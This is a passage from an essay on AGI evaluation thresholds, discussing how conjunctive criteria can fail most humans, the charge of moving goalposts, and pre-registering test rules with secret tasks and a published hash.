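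Take Burnell and colleagues' second profile, in which a system is above the human median in all ten faculties. This might seem to describe a slightly above-average person. But if the ten abilities were independent, only one person in 1,024 would fit it. They aren't independent, since people who do well in one area tend to do well in others. If the scores followed a normal distribution and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, about 9% of people would be above the median in all ten. So a test that required this profile would fail roughly nine adults in ten. (Burnell and colleagues don't propose it as a definition of AGI.)

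The same thing can happen with four criteria. If 90% of competent workers pass each part, the share who pass all four could be as low as 60% if different people fail each part. The testers should try the whole threshold on competent workers first, and lower the pass marks until a large majority of them, perhaps 80%, pass all four parts.

Comparing a system with specialists would be harsher still, because nobody can match an experienced accountant, an experienced paralegal and eight other experts at all ten jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this standard, which they describe as a "superhuman aggregate" of many people's knowledge and skills. The illustrative threshold avoids it by comparing the system with people who are new to the work. An ordinary adult can't do ten occupations today but could probably learn the basics of any one of them, and the system has to do something similar to pass.

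Some people would still fail, including the person with amnesia if she had no diary. But the threshold only tests whether a system can take on and keep up unfamiliar office work, and some intelligent people can't do that.

### Moving the goalposts

The opposite complaint is that critics make the test harder every time a system passes. Forrester calls this independent commentators' biggest mistake, and its main example is Marcus. He co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", but he turned to the ten tasks in his bet when Huang declared that AGI had arrived. Forrester thinks several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

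Marcus and Brundage made their bet at the end of 2024 and the definition came out in October 2025, both before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. So Marcus didn't invent either standard to exclude Astra. But Forrester is right that a critic with two standards can cite whichever one a system is further from meeting.

Changing a test is sometimes right. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintentional cues. Once people discovered this, a harder test was obviously fair. Ideas of intelligence also change. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, told the magazine that before encyclopedias and the internet, people saw knowing many facts as a hallmark of intelligence, and that we now value solving new problems more.

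Outsiders can't easily tell whether a critic has found a real flaw in a test or just dislikes the result. This would be easier if the testers published the kinds of task, the human results, the permitted aids, the cost limit, the pass marks and the number of retests before anyone runs the test. The tasks themselves have to stay secret, but an independent body could hold them. The testers could also publish a *cryptographic hash* of the task file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone altered a task.

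Each version of the test would have a date, and a pass would be permanent, just as drivers usually keep their licences when a country makes its driving test harder. A critic could argue that the 2027 test was too easy and propose a better one for 2028, but would have to admit that the system had passed the 2027 test.

Fixing the rules in advance also restrains companies. Anyone making a point about Astra can currently quote whichever of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores suits them. If a threshold specified the harness, only one of those scores would count.

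Developers will train their systems for any test they can read about, so testers can set the rules for choosing tasks in advance but can't publish the tasks. If the tasks must also use software released after a system's training ended, testers can't write them in advance, and someone has to choose them later under the published rules, which leaves some room for bias. The human comparison can also change. If office workers increasingly use AI assistants, people tested in 2028 will do better than those tested in 2026, and the threshold will rise even though its wording is the same. Testers should therefore keep the human results, and the tools people used to get them, fixed as well.

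People can still disagree about the definition of AGI after a test is fixed. Chen and colleagues could still hold that a system qualifies without meeting any of the test's requirements, and others will want a test that includes driving a car. But two people can bet on AGI without wider agreement if they settle on a test, and which version of it, before the result is known.
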